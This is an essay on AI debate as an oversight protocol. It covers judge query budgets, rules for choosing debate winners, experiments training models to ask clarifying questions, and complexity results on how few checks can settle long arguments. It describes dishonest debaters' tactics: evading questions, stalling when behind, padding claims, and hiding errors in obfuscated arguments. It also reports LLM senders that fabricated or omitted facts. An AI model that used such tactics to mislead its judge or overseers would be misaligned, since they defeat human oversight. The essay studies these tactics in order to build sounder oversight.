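The analysis so far treats a query's reliability as fixed, but a debater who answers the judge's questions can lower it. Suppose the judge gives each side a 50% chance of being right and asks a question whose answer would normally point to the correct verdict 70% of the time. The dishonest debater has a 30% chance of winning if it replies informatively and a 50% chance if it replies vaguely. Either way, the judge incurs the charge and has one fewer query left.

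Dishonest debaters in OpenAI's 2019 debates ignored questions or pretended to misunderstand them, even though questions weren't limited. With a limit, the judge could get a question back when the debater doesn't answer it, but someone then has to decide what counts as an answer, and debaters will argue about that too. The judge could also treat evasion as evidence. If honest debaters dodge 20% of questions and dishonest ones 40%, a dodge lowers the judge's credence in that debater's answer from 50% to 33%. A dishonest debater could escape this by dodging only as often as honest ones do, but then it could stall on only one question in five. Treating evasion as evidence also penalizes honest debaters who can't give a straight reply to a confused question.

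Delay is most attractive to the side that is behind, especially if the judge can abstain. Suppose a debater gets 1 for winning, −1 for losing and zero if the judge abstains. If the judge is 78% confident that the debater is wrong, an immediate verdict is worth −0.56 to the debater on average. But if the penalty for a wrong verdict is *W* = 4, the judge won't rule below 80% confidence, so the debater can get zero just by keeping the judge from learning anything useful from the next query. Designers could count an abstention as a loss for both sides, but that would punish the honest debater equally. It would be better to pass the case to a more careful reviewer and score both debaters on that verdict, though this would take up the reviewer's time.

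A fine for each unanswered question would also discourage delay. It would be safer than a charge per round, since a losing debater couldn't reduce it by ending the debate early. Word limits, like those that Kenton and colleagues place on critics, restrict how much a debater can say but don't make the debater address the question.

A debater can also make more claims than the judge can check. If one of 30 claims is false and the judge checks three at random, the chance of finding it is 10%. Debate is supposed to solve this by having the opponent point to the false claim, but a dishonest opponent can dispute true claims just as easily. If it disputes all 30, the judge still doesn't know which three to check.

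In *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for answering questions about financial documents, an adversarial agent attacks each disputed claim and rates the severity of its objections as low, medium or high. Only a high rating triggers another rebuttal, and no claim gets more than two. The amount of checking therefore grows with the number of serious objections rather than the number of claims. This relies on honest ratings, but a debater rewarded for winning would rate every objection high unless it was penalized for each one that failed.

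Designers could instead rule against any debater caught making a false claim. That makes padding risky, but it also punishes honest mistakes. A debater who makes 30 claims and gets each one right 99% of the time has a 26% chance of making at least one error. The rule is partly meant to encourage debaters to make fewer claims, but some true answers need a long argument.

*Tribunal* deals with concealment differently. Its advocates hold twelve evidence cards between them and choose which to show. The jurors can see how many cards each side holds and how many it has shown, so they can tell that an advocate is holding something back, though not what. A debate could similarly show the judge how many questions each side has left unanswered. Designers could also penalize tactics directly. *sophistry_bench*, a training environment based on the hidden-story debates of Khan and colleagues, has a verifier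 that breaks sophistry down into components. With any such score, debaters may learn to mislead in ways it doesn't cover.

### Training language models to ask at a cost

Most experiments that penalize models for asking questions involve a cooperative user, but they still show whether a model can learn to weigh the value of a question against the penalty for asking it.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy used lines from shopping dialogues. In 1,701 of the 2,483 test cases, only one item fits, and the model should answer immediately. In the others, it has to narrow down a list by asking about attributes such as price, brand and position. A scripted user always answers truthfully. All the methods below start from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

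| Method | Accuracy | Questions per case | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Ask once, always | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.684 |
| Untrained, free to choose | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 |
| Trained to imitate ideal questioning | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 |
| The same, then GRPO | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0.926 |
| The same, plus a separately trained chooser | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 |

The model did worse when left to itself than if it had never asked a question. It asked in 52% of the cases that didn't need a question and failed to ask in 74% of the cases that did. Many of its questions offered further help, such as adding an item to the cart.

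Imitation training fixed nearly all of this, but further training on the payoff sometimes undid part of the improvement. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training cases. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more. The most successful method left the imitation-trained model unchanged and trained a small separate component to choose between asking and answering.

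Even that component was unstable in a shorter run. When more than one item was still possible, it asked 95% of the time after the second round of training and never after the third. The figures for the next five rounds were 21%, 84%, 0%, 4% and 68%. Its estimates of the value of asking and of answering had become almost equal, so a tiny change in either could reverse its decision in nearly every situation. But the true values were far apart. With two items left, guessing earns zero on average, while asking a question that separates them and then answering correctly earns 0.9. With longer training, all five runs settled at a payoff of about 0.94.

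Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial reports. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. After training on example dialogues, the model never asked for clarification. When the prompt required it to ask first, it always did, and its answers scored 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.312 for answering directly. When the prompt left the choice open, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

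They then added a reward of 0.30 for asking when the question was ambiguous, and a penalty of 0.30 for not asking when it was ambiguous or asking when it was clear. The trained model asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answers scored 0.795. Without the reward and penalty, the trained model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions. But clear questions are so much more common that they would still take up about 60% of the model's queries, which is too many for a judge who can ask only a few.

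Rajput and Vogelstein trained a coding model on tasks with ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete instructions. They measured the average share of tests that its code passed under several budgets for the average number of questions. They did two training runs at each of the three budgets shown here.

| Budget in training | Questions per task | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
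| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

Budgets of 0 and 0.25 left the model below its untrained score, and budgets above 1 brought no further gain. The trained models tended to ask more questions on tasks with several defects. On tasks where they asked none, the share of tests passed still rose from 73.7% to 81.1% at a budget of 1.0. Part of that rise may come from choosing better when to ask, but the training also made the model a better programmer.

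The questions also seem to have improved. One task description ended before explaining what to do with a list of numbers. The untrained model asked what should happen if the list was empty, while a trained one asked what the task was.

Telling a model the cost of a question is apparently not enough without training. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), models could ask a person for help at a stated cost from 1 to 10, and none of them adjusted properly to it. Two models asked every time at every cost. Another asked only 19–29% of the time, even when the cost was low. A fourth asked in 11% to 89% of cases depending on the wording of the prompt, but the stated cost made no difference. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to give the model the costs as an input during training and reward it accordingly.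 A judge trained this way might cope with a change in *c* or *F* without retraining.

### From helpful users to opposed debaters

The failures in these experiments probably carry over to debate. A judge that ignores the stated price of a question, or learns in training never to ask, will have the same trouble whoever answers. The successes are harder to transfer, because the people and programs answering the questions were cooperative. Khebour and Krishnaswamy used a scripted user, and the other two training experiments used AI models that had been given the full instructions or the user's real intention.

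A model trained on such answers could learn to trust replies too much. Suppose it has learned that replies are right 95% of the time, and it then judges a debate in which they are right 60% of the time. Starting from 50% confidence, it would move to 95% after one reply and give a verdict. At *R* = 1 and *W* = 4, its expected score would be 0.75 by its own estimate, but it would lose 1.0 on average, so abstaining would have been better.

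The best kind of question may also depend on who is answering. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained to get the most from a few exchanges asked people fewer yes-or-no questions. This makes sense with a cooperative person, because an open question can bring out several facts at once. But a debater could respond to an open question by answering a slightly different one, so a judge may be better off with narrow questions that are hard to dodge.

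Queries can hurt a judge's accuracy even when an impartial source answers them. In Marcellino's *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, judges put their questions to a model with no stake in the verdict, and a few queries still raised their failure rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. The judges had no training in what to ask, and the debaters had already chosen which claims to show them.

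## Choosing debate rules when only two arguments can be heard

A judge who is bad at choosing questions may still be able to choose good rules. The judge can announce in advance which replies will win, instead of weighing each argument as it arrives, and the debaters will plan around those rules.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, worked out the best rules for a very small debate. Five facts, numbered 1 to 5, each independently favour answer A or answer B with equal probability. The right answer is the one most facts favour. Debater A always wants the verdict to be A, and debater B always wants B. Both know all five facts, and the judge knows none. To make an argument, a debater proves one fact that favours their own side. Debaters can't lie, and the judge has time for only two arguments. With time for three, the judge could always reach the right answer by asking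 debater A to prove three facts and choosing A only if debater A succeeds.

The five facts can combine in 32 ways, which the paper calls states. In 30 of these states, each debater can prove at least one fact in their favor, so hearing one argument from each side and counting them is almost useless. The judge needs a better way to use the arguments.

| Procedure | Fewest wrong verdicts in 32 states | Error rate |
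|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 16 | 50% |
| Both sides speak at once | 5 | 15.6% |
| One debater gives both arguments | 4 | 12.5% |
| One debater speaks, the other replies | 3 | 9.4% |

### One speaker, or two at once

Suppose only debater A speaks, and must prove two facts to win. If any two facts suffice, A wins wrongly in all ten states where exactly two facts favour A. The judge can reduce these errors by splitting the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requiring both facts to come from the same group. A debater with three favourable facts always has two in one group, so A never loses wrongly. A wins wrongly in only four states, where A's only favourable facts are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

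No other list of accepted pairs does better. Each accepted pair causes one wrong verdict, in the state where only those two facts favour A, so a list of five or more pairs causes at least five. A list of three or fewer makes A wrongly lose in some of the ten states where exactly three facts favour A. Each pair lets A win in three of those ten states. In any list of three pairs, at least two share a fact and both let A win in the same state, so the list lets A win in at most eight. It therefore causes at least five wrong verdicts, three for A and two against. A list of two pairs or fewer causes at least six.

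When both debaters speak at once, even the best rule gives five expected errors across the 32 states. One such rule arranges the facts in a circle and lets B win only by proving a fact next to the one A proves. In 22 states, the side that should win has an argument that guarantees a win. In the other ten, each debater has to guess what the other will say, and the wrong side wins half the time, which accounts for the five errors.

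### The best rule for replies

If B hears A's argument before answering, the judge can get down to three wrong verdicts with this rule:

| A opens by proving fact | B wins by proving fact | A's opening is safe if these all favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4, 5 |

Suppose facts 2, 3 and 5 favour A, so A should win. If A opens with 3, B wins by proving 4. If A opens with 5, B wins by proving 1 or 4. But if A opens with 2, B needs to prove 3 or 5, and both favour A, so A wins.

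A wrongly wins when only facts 1 and 2 favour A, or only facts 3 and 4. A wrongly loses when only facts 1, 3 and 5 favour A, because B can then answer any opening argument A makes. All three errors occur when the facts split three to two. Glazer and Rubinstein count every wrong verdict equally, but a judge would probably mind errors in such close cases least.

The proof that every rule produces at least three wrong verdicts uses the sets in the last column. Any rule gives A at most five such sets, one for each opening, and A wins when every fact in at least one of them favours A. If a set has only one fact, B has no answer to that opening, and at least five verdicts are wrong. A set of two facts causes one wrong verdict and lets A win in three of the ten states where exactly three facts favour A. A set of three causes no wrong verdicts but lets A win in only one of those ten states.

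- With no sets of two, A can win at most five of the ten states, so at least five verdicts are wrong.
- With one, A can win at most seven, and the total is at least 3 + 1 = 4.
- With two, A can win at most nine, and the total is at least 1 + 2 = 3.
- With three or more, those sets alone cause three wrong verdicts.

### What an omitted fact tells the judge

Under this rule, A wins if A opens with 1 and B replies with 3, and also if A opens with 3 and B replies with 1. With facts 4 and 5, B wins whichever comes first. So the strength of a reply depends on the argument it answers, even though all five facts are equally informative and independent. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains pairs like 1 and 3, where neither fact is a winning answer to the other.

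This is because the judge also learns from what B didn't say. The only winning reply to fact 1 is fact 2, so if B replies with fact 3, fact 2 must favour A. That gives A two facts to B's one, with 4 and 5 unknown, and A is right in three of the four remaining states. If B does reply with fact 2, the judge can infer that A had no safe opening, because A would have used one. Given this, the probability that A is right is only 20%.

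People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had just shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the students had time to cite an improvement in only one city, choosing from Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels.

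The students may have assumed that neighbouring cities have similar schools. Another question made such an assumption less likely. Two people argue over which television channel is better, using an expert's separate reports for each weekday. One cites Tuesday's report, and the other can answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% of 58 students preferred Wednesday's, presumably because skipping Wednesday looks like an admission that its report doesn't help. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a similar result for a disagreement about a band in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*. Told that the musician on the far left was good, about 66% of students preferred to criticize the one next to him rather than the one fourth from the left. These small surveys are about what people find persuasive, and they didn't test whether judges who think this way reach better verdicts.

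Once the arguments are in, the judge has no reason here to abandon the announced rule, because each verdict in the table is also the one more likely to be correct given how the debaters play. But the same debate has another stable pattern, in which A proves the first favourable fact in numerical order and B proves the next one in B's favour. The judge infers the skipped facts and is wrong in seven states. Announcing the better rule is therefore useful even if nothing forces the judge to keep to it, because the debaters then know which pattern to expect. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) identifies a broader class of problems with several informed parties in which the judge doesn't need to be bound by a promise.

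The best rule is also hard to use in practice because nobody could explain it in ordinary language. Suppose the judge can describe cities only as "Far East" (two cities) or "other" (three cities). The best rule for replies is then to answer a city with another from the same group, which gives seven wrong verdicts. Requiring a single speaker to cite two cities from the same group gives only four, so with rules this simple, hearing one side is better than hearing both. An AI judge could follow an arbitrary table more easily than a person could, but someone would still have to work out the table.

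### Naming three facts and refuting one

The three errors would be avoidable if debaters could do more than prove facts in their own favour. Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a rule that makes no errors. Debater A names three facts and claims that all of them favour A. Debater B wins only by proving that one of them favours B. If most facts favour A, A can name three that do, and B cannot refute the claim. If most favour B, any three facts include at least one that favours B, and B knows which.

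The judge needs to examine only one fact, however large the problem is. With 101 facts, A would name 51 and B would still refute one. Cross-examination of a long computation divides the work in the same way.

This rule also works if the debaters can lie, provided the judge can check the disputed fact. B might dispute a true claim, but the check would confirm it and A would win. The verdict is then right as often as the check is. The rule also requires that B can find the false claim and that the question breaks down into facts the judge can check separately.

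Glazer and Rubinstein set this rule aside because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments relate. They also found an error-free rule for debaters who can't lie but can concede a fact to the other side. A's choice of which fact to concede gives the judge extra information.

### One speaker who can lie

The earlier rules would be useless if debaters could lie and no one checked their claims. Both debaters could claim anything in every state, so the verdict couldn't depend on the facts, and the judge would be wrong in 16 of the 32 states.

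Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a single speaker, who can lie, and a judge, who can check one fact. In one example there are three facts, each good or bad, and the judge should accept the speaker's request if at least two are good. Under the best rule, the speaker names two facts as good, and the judge checks one of them at random and accepts if it is good. A speaker with only one good fact names it alongside a bad one and is wrongly accepted half the time. Three of the eight possible states have exactly one good fact, so the judge is wrong in an average of 1.5 states out of eight, or about 19%.

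The judge can't do better than this. Suppose one speaker has facts 1 and 2 in their favor, a second has only fact 1, and a third has only fact 2. The second and third can say whatever the first says. If the judge checks fact 1, the second speaker also passes, and if the judge checks fact 2, the third does. So under any rule, the chances of a wrong verdict for these three speakers add up to at least one. Applying this to each pair of facts gives the minimum of 1.5. A judge who doesn't randomize makes at least two errors.

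These errors would disappear if an opposing debater knew the facts and chose which of the two claims to check, because that debater would always catch a speaker with only one good fact.

A random check can sometimes reveal everything even without an opponent. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, describe a firm that can test a programmer's maths or coding, but not both. Suppose the candidate's true scores are 0.6 in maths and 0.3 in coding. The firm asks the candidate to choose the probability of getting the maths test, and assumes that this probability equals the maths score's share of the total. An honest candidate chooses two thirds. If the firm then sees 0.6 in maths, it infers 0.3 in coding, and if it sees 0.3 in coding, it infers 0.6 in maths.

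A candidate who said one half instead would seem to have a total of 1.2 after the maths test and 0.6 after the coding test. The average is 0.9, the same as for telling the truth, so lying gains nothing. This result holds because the candidate cares about the firm's average estimate, and it fails if the skills are worth more together than separately. According to *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025), the condition for learning everything also fails when the speaker only wants a yes decision, as most debaters do.

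Ball and Gao study a seller who always wants a sale and a buyer who can check one attribute but makes no promises in advance. Suppose a product has three attributes, one of them good. The seller recommends two, including the good one, and the buyer checks one of those at random. The recommendation raises the buyer's chance of finding the good attribute from 33% to 50%. The buyer knows that the seller is steering the check, but at some prices still does best by following the recommendation. At the highest such price, the buyer does no better than by ignoring the seller and checking at random. A judge who lets a debater suggest what to check should therefore give a favourable result less weight.

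Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested games of this kind with people in a laboratory. Outcomes differed significantly depending on whether the sender or the receiver chose what to verify.

In *Verification Required* (2026), Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein ran a larger version with language models in hiring, insurance and used-car sales. The sender knew 12 or 24 attributes, half of which the receiver could check, and the receiver was limited to between two and eight checks. The receiver lost points for each check and for inaccurate estimates. The sender was penalized for each claim, and again if a check exposed a lie.

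One experiment varied the rules for one pair of models to test how checking affected honesty. When the sender could make claims freely and the receiver could not check them, the sender fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver could see the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned, fabrication largely disappeared, but the sender left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate under that rule, and least accurate without checks.

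The receivers should therefore have learned something from omissions, as the judge does in the five-fact debate. Yet in the games with 24 attributes, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini estimated omitted attributes at close to their prior averages. That may be partly reasonable, because a sender could also leave out a good attribute to avoid the cost of claiming it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may draw stronger inferences from omissions.

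### When facts differ in weight or number

The five-fact debate gives every fact the same weight, while *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* models evidence of varying strength. If debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can stop once the losing side's remaining evidence could no longer move the judge's belief past the midpoint between the two answers. This saves time without changing the verdict, but the judge needs to know how much that evidence could matter.

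One side may also have far more evidence than the other. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage helps productivity. One has 32 genuine historical examples and the other has eight, but the politician has time to hear only four from each. Both can supply four, so the politician can't tell who has more evidence by counting the examples presented.

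The politician can get around this with an irrelevant criterion, such as preferring countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. More thoroughly, the politician can rank every possible set of four examples at random, announce the ranking, and rule for whoever presents the higher-ranked set. The economist with more examples can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time. If the economists know each other's examples, a more complicated rule lets the politician pick the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

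Random ranking would be wrong 20% of the time with one example each, and 40% of the time with three facts against two. The rankings are also enormous, since the politician's 200 historical periods yield about 65 million sets of four. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their example also treats the side with more supporting cases as right, so the same rule will favour the false side of a question if that side has more genuine examples.

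## How few checks can settle a long argument in theory

The error-free rule for five facts works because one debater commits to a claim and the other picks the fact the judge should check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same division of work to computations with millions of steps and calculate how little the judge has to read.

They study Boolean functions, which take a string of bits (zeros and ones) and return a single bit. One example returns 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. One debater argues that the answer is 0 and the other that it is 1. Both can see the input, and they take turns adding to a transcript. The judge knows the function and can read any bit of the input or the transcript, choosing each one based on the bits already read.

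The debate query complexity of a function is the smallest number k for which some set of rules lets the debater with the true answer force the right verdict on every input, whatever the opponent writes, while the judge reads at most k bits. The length of the transcript doesn't count toward k.

### Checking one gate in a million

A circuit computes a Boolean function in small steps. Each step is a gate, which combines two bits into one by a fixed rule. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. The last gate gives the answer, and the circuit's size is its number of gates.

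In cross-examination, Alice argues that the answer is 0 and Bob that it is 1. The debate then has four steps:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob points to one gate.
3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate, and the values of the gate's two inputs.
4. Bob wins if Alice's value doesn't follow from the inputs, or if he has pointed to the last gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

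Suppose the question is whether the string 1, 0, 1, 1 has an odd number of ones. It has three, so the answer is yes, or 1, and Alice is wrong. The circuit has three gates, and each outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

| Gate | Inputs | True value | Alice writes | Does her value follow from its inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first two bits (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | last two bits (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | no |
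| 3 | gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | yes, from the values she wrote |

Alice needs the last gate to be 0, so she has to cheat somewhere. She has hidden the error in gate 2, which makes gate 3 look correct. Bob points to gate 2, and the judge can see the mistake without looking at the other gates.

This works for any circuit. If every gate's value followed from its inputs, the last gate would show the true answer. So when the true answer is 1, Alice has to leave either a faulty gate or a 1 at the last gate, and Bob can point to it. When the true answer is 0, she can write the true values, and Bob can't win no matter where he points.

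Naming one gate out of *m* takes log₂(*m*) bits, rounded up. The judge reads those bits and three values, so the debate query complexity is at most log₂(*m*) + 3. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 bits, Bob writes 20, and the judge reads 23. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to what the judge reads.

Twenty of those 23 bits only tell the judge where to look. Counted in acts of checking, the judge has made a single query.

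Alice has to write everything down before Bob points to the disputed gate. If she could fill in the values afterwards, she would choose two inputs that fit it. Dishonest debaters in OpenAI's 2019 experiments shifted their claims similarly. A long transcript prevents this because Alice has committed to every step without knowing which one Bob will pick. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads *k* bits never needs more than 2ᵏ rounds, because the debaters can skip any round that the judge would never look at.

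A second method suits circuits with low depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from the input to the answer. The debaters start at the last gate and work backwards. If it is an AND gate and Alice says its output is 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, so she points to one she says is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob, who thinks the gate's output is 1, points to an input he says is 1. They continue in turn until they reach a bit of the original input, whose value decides the debate. The judge reads one bit for each turn and then the input bit, so the total is at most the depth plus one.

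Here the transcript is short and the judge doesn't check any gate. The debate follows a single line of argument, like the one about the holiday in Alaska or Bali. For a circuit with 1,023 gates in ten layers, the judge reads 11 bits, compared with 13 for cross-examination. But for a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, the judge would read 1,001 bits, compared with only 23 for cross-examination.

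### The least a judge can read

The judge can't avoid reading some bits when the answer depends on every bit of the input, as it does when the question is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The judge must be able to reach each input bit in at least one possible debate. The first bit the judge reads is always in the same position. The second position can depend on the first result, so there are two possible second positions and, likewise, four possible third positions. A judge who reads three bits can therefore reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 positions across all possible debates. Reading 19 bits allows at most 524,287 positions and reading 20 allows at most 1,048,575, so the judge must read at least 20 bits for an input of a million bits. In general, the minimum is about log₂(*n*) for an input of *n* bits.

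For a million-bit input, the judge needs at least 20 queries, and cross-examination gets close to that minimum only when the circuit is small. The odd-or-even circuit has 999,999 gates, so the judge reads 23 bits. A problem that takes *n*² gates would need 43 bits by the same method, and one that takes *n*³ would need 63. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of this size requires only around 20 queries however complex the problem, which is too optimistic as a general figure. Even 63 bits is a tiny number, though, and a cleverer protocol might need fewer.

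Proving that no better protocol exists would be hard. If the judge had to read at least log₂(*n*) + 6 bits to settle a problem whose solutions are easy to check, solving that problem would also take a circuit of at least 8*n* gates. The best bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for any specific problem of this kind is about 5*n*, and improving such bounds is famously difficult.

Letting the judge choose positions at random barely helps. For a function that depends on every input bit, a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂(*n*) − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit input. Random checks were useful against the single speaker in Glazer and Rubinstein's work because nobody else could choose what to check, but in cross-examination Bob already does that.

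The proof also shows why the judge needs some access to the facts. Suppose two inputs differ in one bit and have opposite answers. The debater for 0 argues as if the input were the one whose answer is 0, and the debater for 1 argues as if it were the other. Whichever input is real, the transcript is the same, with one debater honest and the other lying, so the judge can tell the inputs apart only by checking the bit where they differ. A judge who can reach fewer than an eighth of the input bits can't check that bit in at least seven eighths of such pairs, and gets one input in each of those pairs wrong. The error rate is then at least 7/16, which is more than a third.

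### Problems too long to write out

Debate can handle some computations that would take longer than the age of the universe, even though Alice can't write out every step. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The time needed may grow exponentially. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting an enormous collection of objects that are each easy to check. The computer can go through them one by one, remembering only the current object and the count so far.

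A polynomial-time judge working alone can decide only problems in P. Irving and colleagues proved that the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if two debaters argue optimally for a polynomial number of steps.

Two debaters can reduce a long argument to a single check by repeatedly halving the disputed part. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps ends in "yes". She writes down the state of the computer at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the error. Alice then gives the state halfway through that half, and so on. After 100 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

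Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that the judge doesn't need to read most of this debate either. The judge's method of reaching a verdict is a computation of manageable length, so it can be written as a circuit. Alice can write out every gate of that circuit, and Bob can point to a faulty one. The judge then checks that gate instead of doing the whole computation. For any PSPACE problem, the judge needs to read only a fixed multiple of log₂(*n*) bits.

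The converse is also true. If a judge can decide a question by reading that few bits, the judge can reach only a polynomial number of positions. A table of polynomial size can then list what the judge should read next after each possible result, and the debate needs only a polynomial number of rounds. The judge may need to receive this table in advance, because there may be no efficient way to compute it. The functions whose debate query complexity is at most a fixed multiple of log₂(*n*) are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of added advice that depends only on the length of the input.

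These results assume the best possible debaters. To report the computer's halfway state honestly, Alice has to know what that state would be after 2⁹⁹ steps. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

### What a real judge would have to get right

In the theorem, the judge never makes a mistake about a step, but occasional random mistakes would do little harm. If the judge gets one step in 10,000 wrong at random, a debate that ends with the judge checking a single step would lead to the wrong verdict 0.01% of the time, however long the computation is. If the judge instead checked every step of a million-step argument, they would make about 100 mistakes.

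Predictable mistakes are far more dangerous. Suppose the judge always misjudges the same 1 in 10,000 steps. A circuit with 2²⁰ gates then contains about 105 steps that fool the judge. If Bob is dishonest and can find one of them, he points to it and wins every time. Because the debaters control which step the judge sees, the reliability of the verdict depends much less on the judge's average accuracy than on the judge's accuracy on the steps that a capable opponent would choose.

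Each step also needs a definite right answer. In a debate about an AI agent's social science paper, the judge could check whether the agent tested 200 subgroups before it reported one. It would be harder to check whether the agent chose a reasonable definition of poverty, because competent people may disagree. A dishonest debater would try to steer the argument towards steps where such disagreement is possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values as an open problem for their theory.

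The PSPACE result also depends on the debaters being able to write the judge's reasoning as a circuit, which nobody can do for a human judge. An AI judge runs on a known computation, but debaters may not have access to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries would be enough when the judge is a large language model whose structure the debaters can't use. Cross-examining an ordinary computation avoids this problem because the disputed steps are part of the task rather than the judge's reasoning.

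### Flaws that neither debater can find

The most serious assumption is that Bob can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes how this fails in the "obfuscated arguments problem", where a dishonest debater makes an argument with so many parts that the honest debater can't work out which one is wrong.

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled how the problem came to light at OpenAI. Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems. When the dishonest side found a way to win, the team changed the rules and tried again. This worked until a dishonest debater gave a complicated argument that sounded right but contained an error neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point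 to it. The team found no rule that fixed this.

A cleaner example is a number too large for either debater to factor. Alice claims that the number is prime, meaning no smaller number except 1 divides it exactly. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run a standard test that proves the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so he knows that at least one of the 1,000 claims is false, but not which. If exactly one is false and he picks at random, he has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Alice can make her argument even though she doesn't know which claim is false either.

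The judge can't solve this by changing who gets the benefit of the doubt. If Alice wins whenever Bob fails to name the flaw, a dishonest Alice can win by making her argument complicated enough. If Bob wins by insisting that a flaw exists somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long argument, even a correct one.

Debate query complexity avoids the issue by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob would factor the number. But a superintelligent model is "not infinitely strong", as Irving says in the interview, and real AI systems can be far more capable than the judge and still be unable to factor it.

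In this example, if the rules allow it, Bob can ignore Alice's 1,000 claims and present his own test, which consists of ordinary arithmetic that Alice can check and the judge can settle one step at a time. Obfuscation does the most damage when the honest debater has no such argument. A physicist may be confident that a proposed explanation is wrong because it resembles others that failed, but be unable to turn that experience into steps that a layperson can check.

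### Debate between limited debaters

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) design protocols for cases where the honest debater has a checkable method. Debate is doubly efficient when both the judge and the honest debater can do their part with limited effort. The honest debater can win by simulating a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many, whereas in the 2018 theory it might have to simulate an exponential number itself. The protocols also cover computations that involve chance, which matters because AI systems often give different answers to the same question.

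In the simplest case, Alice and Bob both know a procedure that answers the question in a feasible number of steps, some of which may be human judgements. Alice writes out her run of the procedure. Bob runs it too and points to the first step where their results differ, so he never has to search for a hidden flaw. Bob could refute the false claim about the prime number this way, provided the debate is about the standard test instead of Alice's list.

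The condition is demanding because somebody has to be able to set out the whole solution as steps that people could in principle check, even if they would never have time to check them all. A routine audit of a company's accounts might qualify. An AI system that recognises a promising drug from millions of past examples might have no such steps, and supervisors most need help with this kind of ability.

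Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, address the harder case, in which Alice can choose how to divide up the problem. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

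With the large number, Bob can give each of Alice's 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true, which is a fair estimate if exactly one is false and he can't tell which. To win, Alice would have to show that some estimate is wrong. She can't, because she knows no better than Bob which claim is false, although the same ignorance protected her before. Under certain conditions, the theory guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

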